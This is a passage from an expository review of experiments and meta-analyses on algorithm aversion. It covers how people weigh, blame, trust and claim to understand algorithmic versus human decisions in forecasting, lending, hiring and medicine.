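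The belief in learning may not explain all of the second increase. Participants read that accuracy was 60 percent in the first three months, 70 percent in the first six months and 80 percent in the first year. If these figures are cumulative and the workload was steady, the algorithm must have been right 90 percent of the time in the last six months, because 70 and 90 average 80. A participant who noticed this had good reason to prefer the improving algorithm even if she did not expect it to learn anything more.

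Another experiment avoids that problem by changing only the algorithm's name. Reich and colleagues asked 200 people to estimate the quality of an artwork, with a 10-cent prize at stake for matching an art curator's opinion. Participants could use their own estimate or hand the task over. 43.6 percent handed it to an "algorithm", while 66.7 percent handed it to a "machine learning algorithm". The wording made a large difference, but the longer name may suggest newer or more powerful technology as well as an ability to learn, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of believing that an algorithm can learn either.

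The last study makes the effect look smaller. In it, 800 people rated whether they would rather have a curator or an algorithm pick an artwork for them, from 0 (the curator) to 100 (the algorithm). An improving sales record raised the average for the algorithm from 41 to 48, but participants still leaned towards the curator. Half knew they might receive a copy of the artwork, but this made no detectable difference.

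### Giving more weight to an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They gave people identical advice and told some it came from an algorithm and others it came from people. They measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

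If someone first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and ends at 120, the weight on the advice is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. They have averaged their estimate with the advice, which is generally the best policy when the advice comes from one randomly chosen person. People usually move only 30 to 35 percent of the way toward the advice.

| Task | Participants | Weight when from an algorithm | Weight when from people |
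|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict the chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The first two tasks offered raffle tickets for accurate answers. In the photograph task, the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164, so people who moved their estimates further towards the advice did better. The dating task is perhaps where one would least expect people to defer to an algorithm. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a society for the study of judgement and decision making, to predict its result. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to human advice.

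The closest comparison with the earlier bets is an experiment that reused the airline task. Its 403 participants could earn up to a dollar and had not seen anybody's results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent chose the model, compared with 66 percent when it was their own. This is consistent with the finding that people abandon a model after watching it perform because, as Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the earlier studies who had seen no results also preferred the model or were indifferent.

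A model may lose appeal even when people only read about its errors. In the airline version of the adjustable-forecast experiment, participants read that the model missed by 4.3 ranks on average, and 47 percent chose it over their own forecasts when they could not adjust it. In another experiment, where people had read no such figure, 66 percent chose the model. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different participants, and the choice covered 20 forecasts in one but a single forecast in the other.

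The human advice in the table came from other participants, not experts. In the airline experiment, the alternative to another participant was a "sophisticated model", so a preference for the model is unsurprising. These results are therefore consistent with the higher trust people place in human experts, and they provide little evidence about whether people would choose an algorithm over a doctor.

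People can also give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In another test, 671 people received advice either from one person picked at random from a pool of 314 or from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice 0.34. By the averaging rule, the person's advice deserved about 0.5. Logg and colleagues argue that the algorithm's advice deserved 1, because the average of 314 estimates is so much better than one person's guess. By these standards, participants undervalued the algorithm's advice by a wider margin than the person's.

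In the photograph task, people who were better with numbers gave the algorithm's advice more weight. Older participants relied on it as much as younger ones.

Experts were the exception. Logg and colleagues asked 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public to do the photograph task and make three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by a certain date. The public again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the public's were more accurate when it came from an algorithm, because the professionals had largely ignored it.

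These professionals ignored people as well as the algorithm, so an organisation that saw them reject the algorithm could wrongly conclude that they distrust machines in particular. The result is suggestive rather than firm, because there were only 70 professionals and the groups differed in many ways besides expertise.

### Mistakes that anyone can see

A forecast that a student finished at the 60th percentile does not look wrong until somebody reveals the answer, but some mistakes look wrong immediately. In their conference paper *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman call a mistake blatant if even people with little expertise can confidently recognise it.

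In four experiments, people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make blatant mistakes. Blatant mistakes reduced reliance more than equally large ones that were harder to spot. This held for a predictive model in an estimation task and a large language model in a reasoning task. In both tasks, participants avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm. The researchers also directly replicated an influential earlier study and found that blatant mistakes contributed to the algorithm aversion in it.

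This is a problem for the claim that people are especially unforgiving of machines. If people cut their reliance on a person just as much after the same obvious mistake, then some of what researchers call algorithm aversion is an ordinary reaction to seeing an easy thing done wrong. That reaction could still look like a bias against machines if machines and people tend to make different kinds of mistakes. A model that is accurate on average may occasionally give an answer that no sensible person would, while a person's errors may be larger but more plausible. Someone who saw both would notice the model's errors more easily.

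Caring how obvious a mistake is may be rational for someone who can see only the obvious ones. If an adviser gets an easy question wrong, she may reasonably doubt its answers to hard ones, which she cannot check. This inference is reliable for people, since anyone who is good at hard sums can usually do easy ones, but less so for algorithms, which may fail at something easy and still be excellent at something hard. Müller-Trede and colleagues found that increasing participants' expertise weakened the effect of blatant mistakes, possibly because people with more expertise can judge the rest of the algorithm's work and so rely less on its most obvious failure.

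### Records of success and failure

One theory holds that people see a machine's errors as systematic and a person's as partly chance. If so, a machine's past record should affect their expectations more than a person's does. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested how 900 people online reacted to such records, and analysed data from 810 of them.

Participants saw 24 records, each with eight results marked as a success or failure, and decided for each record whether to count on the next result being a success. One of these decisions, chosen at random, earned them 75 pence if it was right. All participants saw the same records, but one group believed they showed stock-market predictions by an AI model, another believed they showed a human's predictions, and the third believed they showed rolls of dice.

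The design lets the researchers separate a person's reaction to a record from her general confidence in its source. For every record with mostly successes, such as six successes and two failures, participants also saw the same record with the successes and failures swapped. The difference between a person's two answers measures how much the record influenced her. Someone who is optimistic about AI in general will be optimistic about both records, so her optimism cancels out.

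Past success influenced people most when they thought the forecaster was human, less when they thought it was an AI, and least when they thought the results came from dice. This is the opposite of what the theory of systematic errors predicts. Perhaps participants thought that people differ more in their talent for picking stocks than AI models do. However, participants reacted similarly to runs of successes by AI and by humans, but strongly expected runs by dice to end.

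Herold and colleagues then told participants how many of their decisions had been right. They had arranged the records' true outcomes so that some people did well and others badly. Participants then chose between an AI and a human forecaster for one more round. Bad news did not put people off AI more than it put them off humans. However, the news was about the participants' own judgement, so the result does not show how they would have reacted to learning that the AI had failed.

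The same choice produced one of the largest preferences for a machine in any of these experiments. Among people who had so far seen only dice, 79 percent chose the AI after good news and 84 percent after bad news. The human they could choose instead was a previous participant, not a professional, as in the airline experiment where 88 percent preferred the model.

### Cadets who could take advice from an algorithm or an analyst

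People who will use such systems at work may react differently from the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a target in an imagined military task, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Cadets earned a few course points for finishing the survey, whether or not they were right, so they had much less to lose than people betting on a forecast.

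The researchers conclude that cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. They suggest that military education and experience with AI may be the reason, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets they invited took part, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

Kahn and colleagues define algorithm aversion as rejecting an algorithm's recommendation in favour of one's own judgement. By that definition, someone who ignores all advice is averse to algorithms, just as the national security professionals would be. Including a human analyst makes it possible to separate aversion to algorithms from a general reluctance to take advice. If people rejected correct advice a hypothetical 40 percent of the time, whether it came from an algorithm or an analyst, none of the rejection would be specific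 to machines. However, the study mainly compares cadets with the public, and a difference in how well those groups use an algorithm does not show that either group trusts it less than it trusts a person.

Rejecting a correct machine can be disastrous. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They had no practice round with correct answers to review, and no time to compare the system's record with their own.

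### From a bet to a robot teammate

Paid choices have a clear advantage over ratings. A participant who bets on the worse forecaster loses money, and researchers can calculate how much because they know how accurate each forecaster is. They can also change the alternative while keeping the algorithm the same, as Logg and colleagues did when they replaced people's own estimates with a stranger's. A participant who gives up even a small part of her pay to avoid an algorithm has acted on her distrust, whereas someone who only says she distrusts algorithms may be repeating a common opinion.

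Participants in the forecasting studies saw 10 or 15 results with the right answer beside each, so they knew how wrong the model had been. A soldier whose robot has just left the agreed route has seen only one act and does not know whether it was wrong. Studies of this kind can show that a run of visible errors drives people away from an algorithm, but they cannot show that a single unexplained act does, because participants know the model is meant to predict a number and can see when it misses.

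The bets are also almost entirely about ability. Participants don't have to consider whether a forecasting model puts their interests first, because it doesn't risk their safety to save time. A robot on a mission may take that risk, and people may react quite differently to an act that seems careless of their lives than to one that seems inaccurate.

Participants also usually had to commit in advance to one forecaster. Even being allowed to change a forecast by 2 percentiles made many more of them willing to use the model. A person walking behind a robot has more control, because she can stop at any moment. This could make her more willing to set out with the robot and soften her reaction when something goes wrong. But she can also abandon the robot as soon as it surprises her, whereas a participant who had bet on the model had to stay with it for all ten forecasts.

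## The same decision by a person or a machine: scenario studies and meta-analyses

In the forecasting bets, the model's forecasts were better than the person's. Scenario studies remove that difference. Researchers describe a single decision, tell some participants that a person made it and others that an algorithm did, and ask everyone to judge it. Only the label differs, so if the groups are large enough to rule out chance, any gap in the ratings comes from what people believe about humans and machines. Scenario studies can also cover topics that forecasting bets cannot, such as fairness, blame and physical harm.

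Participants can infer more from the label than researchers intend, though. "Credit analyst" suggests a trained bank employee, while "statistical model" doesn't indicate who built it or how well. Someone who rates the model lower may be comparing a familiar profession with an unknown product. Most of these experiments are also scenario studies, so participants lose nothing by judging badly.

### Identical loan decisions by an analyst and a model

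Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 Americans a series of ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of how likely that person was to repay. Some participants believed a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others believed a statistical model had. For each applicant, participants guessed whether the prediction was right, learnt whether the applicant had repaid, and then rated the prediction. The best guessers could earn a bonus of up to $1.50, but the ratings did not affect anyone's pay.

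The analyst and the model were each right about six of the ten applicants and wrongly predicted that the other four would not repay. For half of the participants, those four were two men and two women. For the other half, the analyst or model misjudged all four women who repaid and no men.

At the end, participants rated the model lower than the analyst on every question, by d = 0.27 for accuracy, 0.33 for fairness, 0.41 for how well they understood the predictions and 0.53 for whether their own bank should use this analyst or model. People apparently felt that they understood the analyst better, even though both groups saw the same facts about each applicant and neither received any reasons. That would make sense if people project their own reasoning onto other people but not onto software.

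Participants could also leave comments. Of the 44 classifiable comments on the analyst, 25 percent contained praise, compared with 6 percent of the 34 on the model. Two people who had watched the analyst misjudge every woman who repaid still called the analyst fair. But complaints about poor performance were also more common for the analyst (32 percent) than for the model (24 percent), so the comments only partly match the ratings.

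Participants rated the biased analyst and the unbiased model about equally. But each of the four groups had only around 45 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Acceptance, blame and punishment

Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, measured a wider range of reactions. Their participants read about John, who had been mistakenly rejected for a job or a mortgage by either a human or an algorithm. The researchers recruited 880 people and analysed answers from 709, after excluding those who had not paid attention or had misread who made the error. All ratings were from 1 to 5.

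| Reaction to the same error | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The error is acceptable | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Negative feelings about the outcome | 3.21 | 3.04 |
| Blame for the decision-maker | 3.38 | 3.81 |
| Accountability of the decision-maker | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Forgiveness | 2.47 | 2.75 |
| Improve the algorithm, or train the human | 4.64 | 4.17 |
| Stop using the algorithm, or fire the human | 3.38 | 2.44 |
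| Keep using the company | 2.80 | 2.83 |

Every gap except the last was statistically significant. Whether people judged the algorithm or the human more harshly depended on the question. They found the algorithm's error less acceptable, with a gap of about d = 0.36 by my calculation from the published averages, but they blamed the human more (about 0.6) and held the human more accountable (about 0.86). A researcher who had asked only about acceptability would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one who had asked only about blame.

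Participants also forgave the algorithm less, even though they blamed it less. This may be because it makes little sense to forgive software. The widest gap, about 0.9, was between abandoning the algorithm and firing the human. This is weak evidence of bias, because firing someone, unlike switching off a program, takes away their livelihood.

The study also allows a test of the near-perfection theory. Some participants read that the algorithm usually outperforms humans at this task, and others read that it performs equally well. Under the theory, the first group should have reacted more strongly to the mistake, but the two groups did not differ in how acceptable they found it or how bad they felt. The severity of the consequences for John also made little difference.

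### Trolleys, crashes and discrimination

In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues gave participants the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The decision-maker was either a human or a robot. People expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one person to save the others, and they blamed the robot more than the human if it did not. So people may blame a robot more for the same inaction because they think it should have acted, not because they are harsher on robots in general.

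Other people may object to any machine making such a choice, even one that always chooses correctly. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports that earlier research found people are averse to machines making moral decisions because they see machines as mindless.

César Hidalgo and colleagues compared how people judge humans and machines across many kinds of harm in their 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*. Participants read scenarios in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. The researchers concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

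*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews evidence that supports only part of this theory. People feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, as the theory predicts. But they consider harm to pedestrians more permissible when an automated vehicle causes it than when a human driver does. If they were judging the vehicle by its outcome and making allowances for the driver's good intentions, they should have considered the harm less permissible when the vehicle caused it. Perhaps a driver is an obvious person to blame, whereas responsibility for an automated car is spread across its makers and owner.

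The lower outrage at algorithmic discrimination is compatible with the loan study, where people rated the biased model poorly. Mok and colleagues asked whether the predictions were fair and whether a bank should use them, not how angry participants were. People can feel little anger at a program and still want the bank to stop using it.

*When Algorithms Fail* (2021) proposed that consumers would respond less negatively to a brand if an algorithm had caused the harm than if a person had. The American Marketing Association's summary of the research, *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), reports that people were more forgiving of failed marketing algorithms than of humans. It also advises companies not to publicise that humans supervise the algorithm, even though such supervision may help to fix it. This advice makes sense if people are forgiving because nobody seems responsible, since a supervisor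 gives them somebody to blame. But in John's case, people were equally willing to keep using the company whether a human or an algorithm had made the error.

### How one failure affects other systems

Longoni and colleagues also ran the 13 experiments in which people generalised from one AI system's failure to others. In one, participants read a news story from Arkansas about a disabled woman whose home care fell from 56 to 32 hours a week after either an algorithm or a person recalculated it. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (d = 0.36).

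With similar stories, the gap was 0.35 in a nationally representative sample and 0.34 among people who had trained or worked in computing and technology. In another experiment, Longoni and colleagues gave 502 people a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms. High scorers generalised as much as low scorers, so not knowing how algorithms work does not seem to be the cause.

Two changes did remove the gap between the second algorithm and the second person. In one experiment, some participants read that different states use different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common. They rated the second algorithm 4.64, compared with 5.28 among people who had not read this. The 4.64 rating no longer differed significantly from the rating for a second person. In the other experiment, a human would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. This lowered the expected chance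 of error from 5.39, the rating for an algorithm deciding alone, to 4.30.

So a human supervisor can reassure people about a future system but, if the marketing research is right, may also make them angrier about one that has already failed. A company or government agency might therefore want to mention its supervisors before anything goes wrong and say less about them afterwards. That would help its reputation but not necessarily the people who need to know who was responsible.

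Generalising from one algorithm's failure to others could deter people from applying for benefits. Parents and expectant parents read that either an algorithm or a person had miscalculated family benefits in Michigan, then said how likely they would be to apply for those benefits if their own state used the same kind of decision-maker. Those in the algorithm group said they would be less likely to apply (d = 0.55). The difference was smaller for disability benefits, in a representative sample (d = 0.27). These were only stated intentions, and a family that needed the money might well apply anyway.

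These experiments had no group that gave ratings without first reading about a failure, so some of the gap could reflect an existing belief that algorithms are bad at calculating benefits. The researchers tried to address this by telling participants in several experiments that 35 to 40 percent of such calculations are wrong. The experiment with different contractors is better evidence, because a general dislike of algorithms should have affected ratings there too. But telling participants that the algorithms have little in common comes close to telling them not to generalise.

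*The AI Double Standard* (2024) examined immoral acts rather than miscalculations. In its first experiment, with 720 participants, an immoral act by a chatbot or a human assistant made people think worse of that assistant and of chatbots or human assistants as a group. The effect on the group did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans. In the second experiment, the effect on the group persisted for AI but not for humans. The evidence that people extend blame more widely among machines than among humans is therefore stronger for errors than for immoral behaviour.

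### The average across hundreds of comparisons

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants in total. The average effect was d = −0.21, meaning that people responded less favourably to AI.

With d = −0.21, the average rating of the AI is about a fifth of a standard deviation below the average rating of the human. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is a difference of 0.3 points. If both sets of ratings form bell curves of equal width, about 92 percent of the area under the curves overlaps. Around 58 percent of the ratings of the AI would then fall below the human's average, where 50 percent would mean no difference. A randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 56 percent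 of the time.

The gap is so small that you could not guess from a single rating whether the person was judging a human or a machine. An experiment would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. It may still matter if it affects millions of decisions, but it does not support the idea that most people strongly distrust machines.

Responses also vary a lot around the average. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded more negatively to robots and other AI with a physical body than to AI assistants or plain algorithms. Responses were also more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. If robots appear more often in studies of dangerous settings, the danger may explain part of the more negative response to AI with a body.

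Aversion to machines has shrunk over time, particularly in judgments of performance and competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. Much of the evidence in this section is from 2021 or earlier, so it may overstate people's aversion now. But researchers have also changed the systems and tasks they study, so the trend does not prove that people have changed their minds about the same machines.

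### Capability and the need for personal treatment

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose that results vary so much because people prefer AI only if they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not call for personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, the researchers tested this on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated each task for how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment it required.

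The supplement gives results for four kinds of task. The figures below come from an analysis of 148 samples, after the researchers removed eight outliers. A positive d means people preferred AI. The last column gives the range in which the true effect in a new study should fall 80 percent of the time.

| AI seems more capable than humans | Task needs personal treatment | Samples | Average d | Likely range in a new study |
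|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 46 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | 14 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | 53 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | 35 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Predicting a product's sales is a task of the first kind. People prefer AI for it, which fits Logg and colleagues' finding that people gave weight to algorithms' advice on song charts. Diagnosing skin cancer is a task of the second kind. AI may be as good as a doctor or better, but patients want someone to consider their particular case. If this is right, telling patients how accurate an AI is will not be enough to win them over.

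The same tool can also look impersonal to one person and personal to another. MIT Sloan gives the example of software that ranks job applications. A recruiter may see a routine sorting task, while an applicant sees a decision about her life.

The ranges in the table are wide, so some studies will find a preference for humans even when AI seems more capable and the task is impersonal. Still, the two ratings predict preferences better than some obvious alternatives. When Qin and colleagues replaced one or both with ratings of how analytical or emotional each task was, they could no longer predict when people would prefer AI.

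These meta-analyses are not fully independent of the individual experiments. Qin and colleagues included the studies by Renier, Dietvorst, Logg and Dzindolet and their colleagues, so the average partly repeats their results. The average also combines trust with other reactions, such as fairness ratings and choices between products, so the d of −0.21 does not estimate how much less people trust machines.

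### Hypothetical questions and real choices

Jennifer Logg and Rachel Schlund argued in 2024 that hypothetical questions produce some of the reported aversion to algorithms. If someone asks whether you would rather have a doctor or an algorithm, you may say the doctor because that seems the normal answer. You might still follow the algorithm's advice when making an actual judgment.

The pooled data partly support this. Zehnle and colleagues found that effects shrank as studies came closer to real life, as expected if artificial questions exaggerate aversion. But a study can be closer to real life because its product or setting is realistic, as well as because its choices have consequences, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of hypothetical questions. Hypothetical questions also cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues gave up real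 money to avoid a model they had watched make errors.

Hypothetical questions do not always produce aversion either. Schaap and colleagues asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income and to choose between a human expert and an algorithm. A table showed each participant the expected return for both options (3 or 21 percent) and whether they would have the final say. The average answer was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), which was not significantly below the midpoint of 4 (d = −0.11).

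Three such experiments on investing and dating, with 841 participants in total, found little evidence of a default aversion to algorithms. The researchers suggest that some earlier studies found one because those studies told participants less about the algorithm than about the person. That would be a different problem from the one Logg and Schlund raise, and easier to fix. But the investing experiment does not rule out a small preference for humans, because by my calculation its results are compatible with a true average from about 3.4 to 4.1.

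*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) observed behaviour with real money at stake. Participants privately saw the result of a random draw and reported it, and higher numbers paid more. A human or a machine might then check the report, and participants caught lying were fined. When participants knew the rules for checking, they cheated by about the same amount whether the checker was a human or a machine. When the rules were unclear, they cheated more with the machine, and tended either to be completely honest or to claim the maximum.

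Cheating is not a direct measure of distrust, because some people may have doubted that an opaque machine would catch them, and others may have felt less ashamed to lie to it. Still, the result suggests that the label "person" or "machine" matters less when people know how a decision will be made. That is one reason why a question with few details might produce a larger gap than a real choice with clear rules.

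### Ratings before and after an error

Even if people do prefer humans on average, it does not follow that they lose trust in machines faster. Suppose people rate a human adviser 5.2 out of 7 and a machine 4.9. Both make the same error, and the ratings fall to 4.2 and 3.9. People trust the machine less at every stage, but the error has cost each adviser exactly one point. The test of a steeper fall is again a difference between differences:

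(machine before − machine after) − (human before − human after)

A positive result means that the machine lost more trust than the person did. The study by Renier and colleagues and the studies of benefits calculations measured reactions only after the error, so they can't provide this number. An average such as −0.21 can't provide it either, because it combines comparisons made with and without errors.

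In the loan study, Mok and colleagues collected ratings after every applicant, so ratings from before and after the first error can be compared. Before the first error, participants rated the model and the analyst about the same, with gaps of no more than d = 0.13. Afterward, they rated the model lower than the analyst by 0.40 on accuracy, 0.34 on fairness and 0.35 on trust. This supports the claim that errors damage trust in machines more than trust in people. It fits less well with the theory that people start with higher expectations of machines, since the early ratings were slightly lower for the model.

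The steeper fall was clear only among participants whose analyst or model made all its errors about women. In that group, the model's ratings fell further than the analyst's on all four questions, with gaps between 0.43 and 0.85. When the errors were about both women and men, the gaps were between 0.11 and 0.35 and not significant. But these gaps were in the same direction and the groups were small, so the results don't show that people forgive a machine's ordinary errors as easily as a person's. Participants also probably could not have recognised a bias against women from the first error alone.

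Prahl and Van Swol (2017) tested the effect of a single piece of bad advice more directly. As Renier and colleagues describe it, participants made 14 forecasts about managing hospital operations, such as how long surgery would take, and had an incentive to be accurate. A computer or a human gave them good advice until the sixth forecast, when the advice was far off. Afterwards, people advised by the computer reduced their use of advice more than people advised by the human did. The study measured reliance rather than ratings, but the bad advice was plainly wrong, not merely unexplained.

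## Experiments on the feeling of understanding

In the loan study by Mok and colleagues, participants felt they understood the analyst better than the model, although neither gave reasons. The participants may have known more about how analysts think, or only believed that they did. In experiments on felt understanding, researchers try to separate these possibilities, and some also test whether people trust or use an algorithm more once they feel they understand it.

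After Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in 2013 to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, a court sentenced him to six years, partly because an algorithm had rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that he could not find out how the algorithm had rated him because it was proprietary. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) point out that judges, recruiters and doctors also assess people without explaining how. They propose that this worries people less because people overestimate how well they understand human decisions.

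### Rate, explain, rate again

The basic procedure comes from research on how well people understand things like mechanical devices. A person rates her understanding of how something works, writes a detailed explanation of it, and then rates her understanding again. If the second rating is lower, trying to explain has shown her that she knew less than she thought. Psychologists call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

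Bonezzi and colleagues applied the idea to decisions in three online experiments with about 400 people each. Participants considered how a judge or an algorithm estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, how a recruiter or an algorithm assesses video interviews, or how a radiologist or an algorithm diagnoses arthritis from scans. These experiments compared separate groups instead of asking the same people twice. Some participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 straight away, and others first had to write an explanation, putting "GAP" wherever they did not know something.

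| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after trying to explain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm estimating the same risk | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm assessing the same interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm reading the same scans | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

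People overestimated their understanding of both humans and algorithms, but more so for humans. They initially rated their understanding of the judge 1.4 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm, but the gap shrank to 0.2 points once they had tried to explain.

Ratings of the algorithms started lower, so they had less room to fall. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the average for the risk algorithm was still two points above the bottom of the scale after people had tried to explain it. But anyone who would have given an algorithm a 1 at the start could not have lowered their rating.

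Ratings for the recruiter stayed 0.8 points higher, or about d = 0.42 based on the published averages. People may really know more about how recruiters work, or one attempt at explaining may not have removed the whole illusion. The ratings cannot settle this, because even the lower ones only record how well people felt they understood. They show that people had claimed to understand more than they could explain, but they do not measure how accurate the explanations were.

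### Projecting one's own reasoning onto others

Bonezzi and colleagues argue that the illusion is stronger for humans because people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person does the same. People do this less with algorithms, which seem less like them. If so, changing how well people think they understand their own reasoning should have more effect on how well they think they understand a judge's reasoning than an algorithm's.

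The researchers tested this with 400 people, who this time rated their understanding before and after trying to explain. Half read that it is rather easy to tell whether a prisoner will reoffend and that ordinary people are pretty good at it. The other half read that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are very bad at it. Before explaining, the first group rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64 on average, and the second group at 3.76. What they read made almost no difference to how well they felt they understood the algorithm (3.96 and 3.99).

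After trying to explain, people who had read that the task was easy lowered their ratings by 1.38 for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those who had read that it was difficult, ratings fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that was not significant. People's ratings of their own reasoning correlated more strongly with their ratings of the judge (0.76) than with those of the algorithm (0.48).

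This fits the theory, but the message was about ordinary people in general, and a judge is a person. A participant told that people find the task easy could have concluded that judges use a simple method, without thinking about her own reasoning.

Another experiment with 400 people avoided that problem. Before rating a radiologist or an algorithm, some participants wrote about fundamental ways they differed from the one they would rate. The exercise lowered felt understanding of the radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25 but did not significantly change felt understanding of the algorithm, so the radiologist's advantage disappeared.

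That also fits projection, since people project less onto those who seem unlike them. But an obvious difference between most people and a radiologist is that the radiologist went to medical school. Remembering this could make people feel they understand radiology less, whether or not they had been projecting.

A version about recruiters, described in the supplement to *The Human Black-Box*, is less open to this objection because recruiting seems less specialised. The same exercise lowered felt understanding of the recruiter from 5.61 to 4.58, still somewhat above the 4.09 for the algorithm. So projection may explain about two thirds of the gap between recruiter and algorithm in this experiment.

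Projection could also make people trust humans less. Someone who knows that she would be tempted to favour applicants like herself may suspect a recruiter of the same bias, but not an algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues raise this possibility, which would fit the preference for machine loan assessors that Rieger and colleagues found.

### Felt understanding, trust and demands for transparency

The recruiter experiment also measured trust. Its 300 participants imagined that they had applied for a job and failed the video screening, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the decision. The average rating was 4.05 for the recruiter, 3.63 for the recruiter after the exercise on differences, and 2.88 for the algorithm.

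*The Human Black-Box* includes a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the gap in trust runs through felt understanding. People felt that they understood the algorithm 1.52 points less than the recruiter, and each point of understanding went with 0.29 points more trust. Multiplying these gives

1.52 × 0.29 ≈ 0.44

Felt understanding accounts for 0.44 points, or about 37 percent, of the 1.18-point gap in trust, and the other 0.74 points must come from something else. The 37 percent figure assumes that felt understanding causes trust. If people who already trust recruiters are more inclined to say they understand them, the true share is smaller.

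Three further experiments, with about 200 people each, measured how much transparency people demand. Participants read about a human or an algorithm making a decision in sentencing, hiring or medical imaging. They then said whether the decision-maker should have to explain exactly what information it used and how it weighed that information. They also said whether giving no explanation would be acceptable.

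| Decision | Transparency demanded of the human (1–7) | Transparency demanded of the algorithm (1–7) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing | 5.17 | 5.79 | 0.59 |
| Hiring | 4.73 | 5.66 | 0.73 |
| Medical imaging | 5.43 | 5.77 | 0.36 |

People demanded more of the algorithm each time, which is the behaviour the dispute over a double standard is about. But they also demanded a lot of humans, with every average above the scale's midpoint of 4. Most people apparently do not think that judges and doctors should be free to withhold their reasons.

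These experiments did not measure felt understanding, so they do not show that the illusion causes the difference in demands. Across topics, the gap in felt understanding only partly matches the gap in demands. Hiring has the largest gap in both, but medical imaging has the second largest gap in felt understanding and the smallest in demands. With only three topics, this is weak evidence either way.

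### Brief explanations of medical AI

If people avoid algorithms partly because they feel they do not understand them, an explanation should make them more willing to use them. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) tested this in five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants, followed by a study of online adverts.

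The first experiment, reported in Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), used the original procedure. Participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They rated how well they understood the process, explained it in their own words and rated their understanding again. Felt understanding of the dermatologist fell significantly, from about 5.1 to 4.5 out of 7. For the algorithm it hardly changed, from 4.0 to 3.8. So people were more aware of how little they knew about the algorithm, although they still felt they understood the doctor better at the end.

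In two later experiments, Cadario and colleagues gave some participants a short explanation of how the doctor or the algorithm makes a diagnosis, then asked how likely they were to use a service that relied on that doctor or algorithm. One explanation was a diagram of what to look for in a mole: asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Another showed an algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles.

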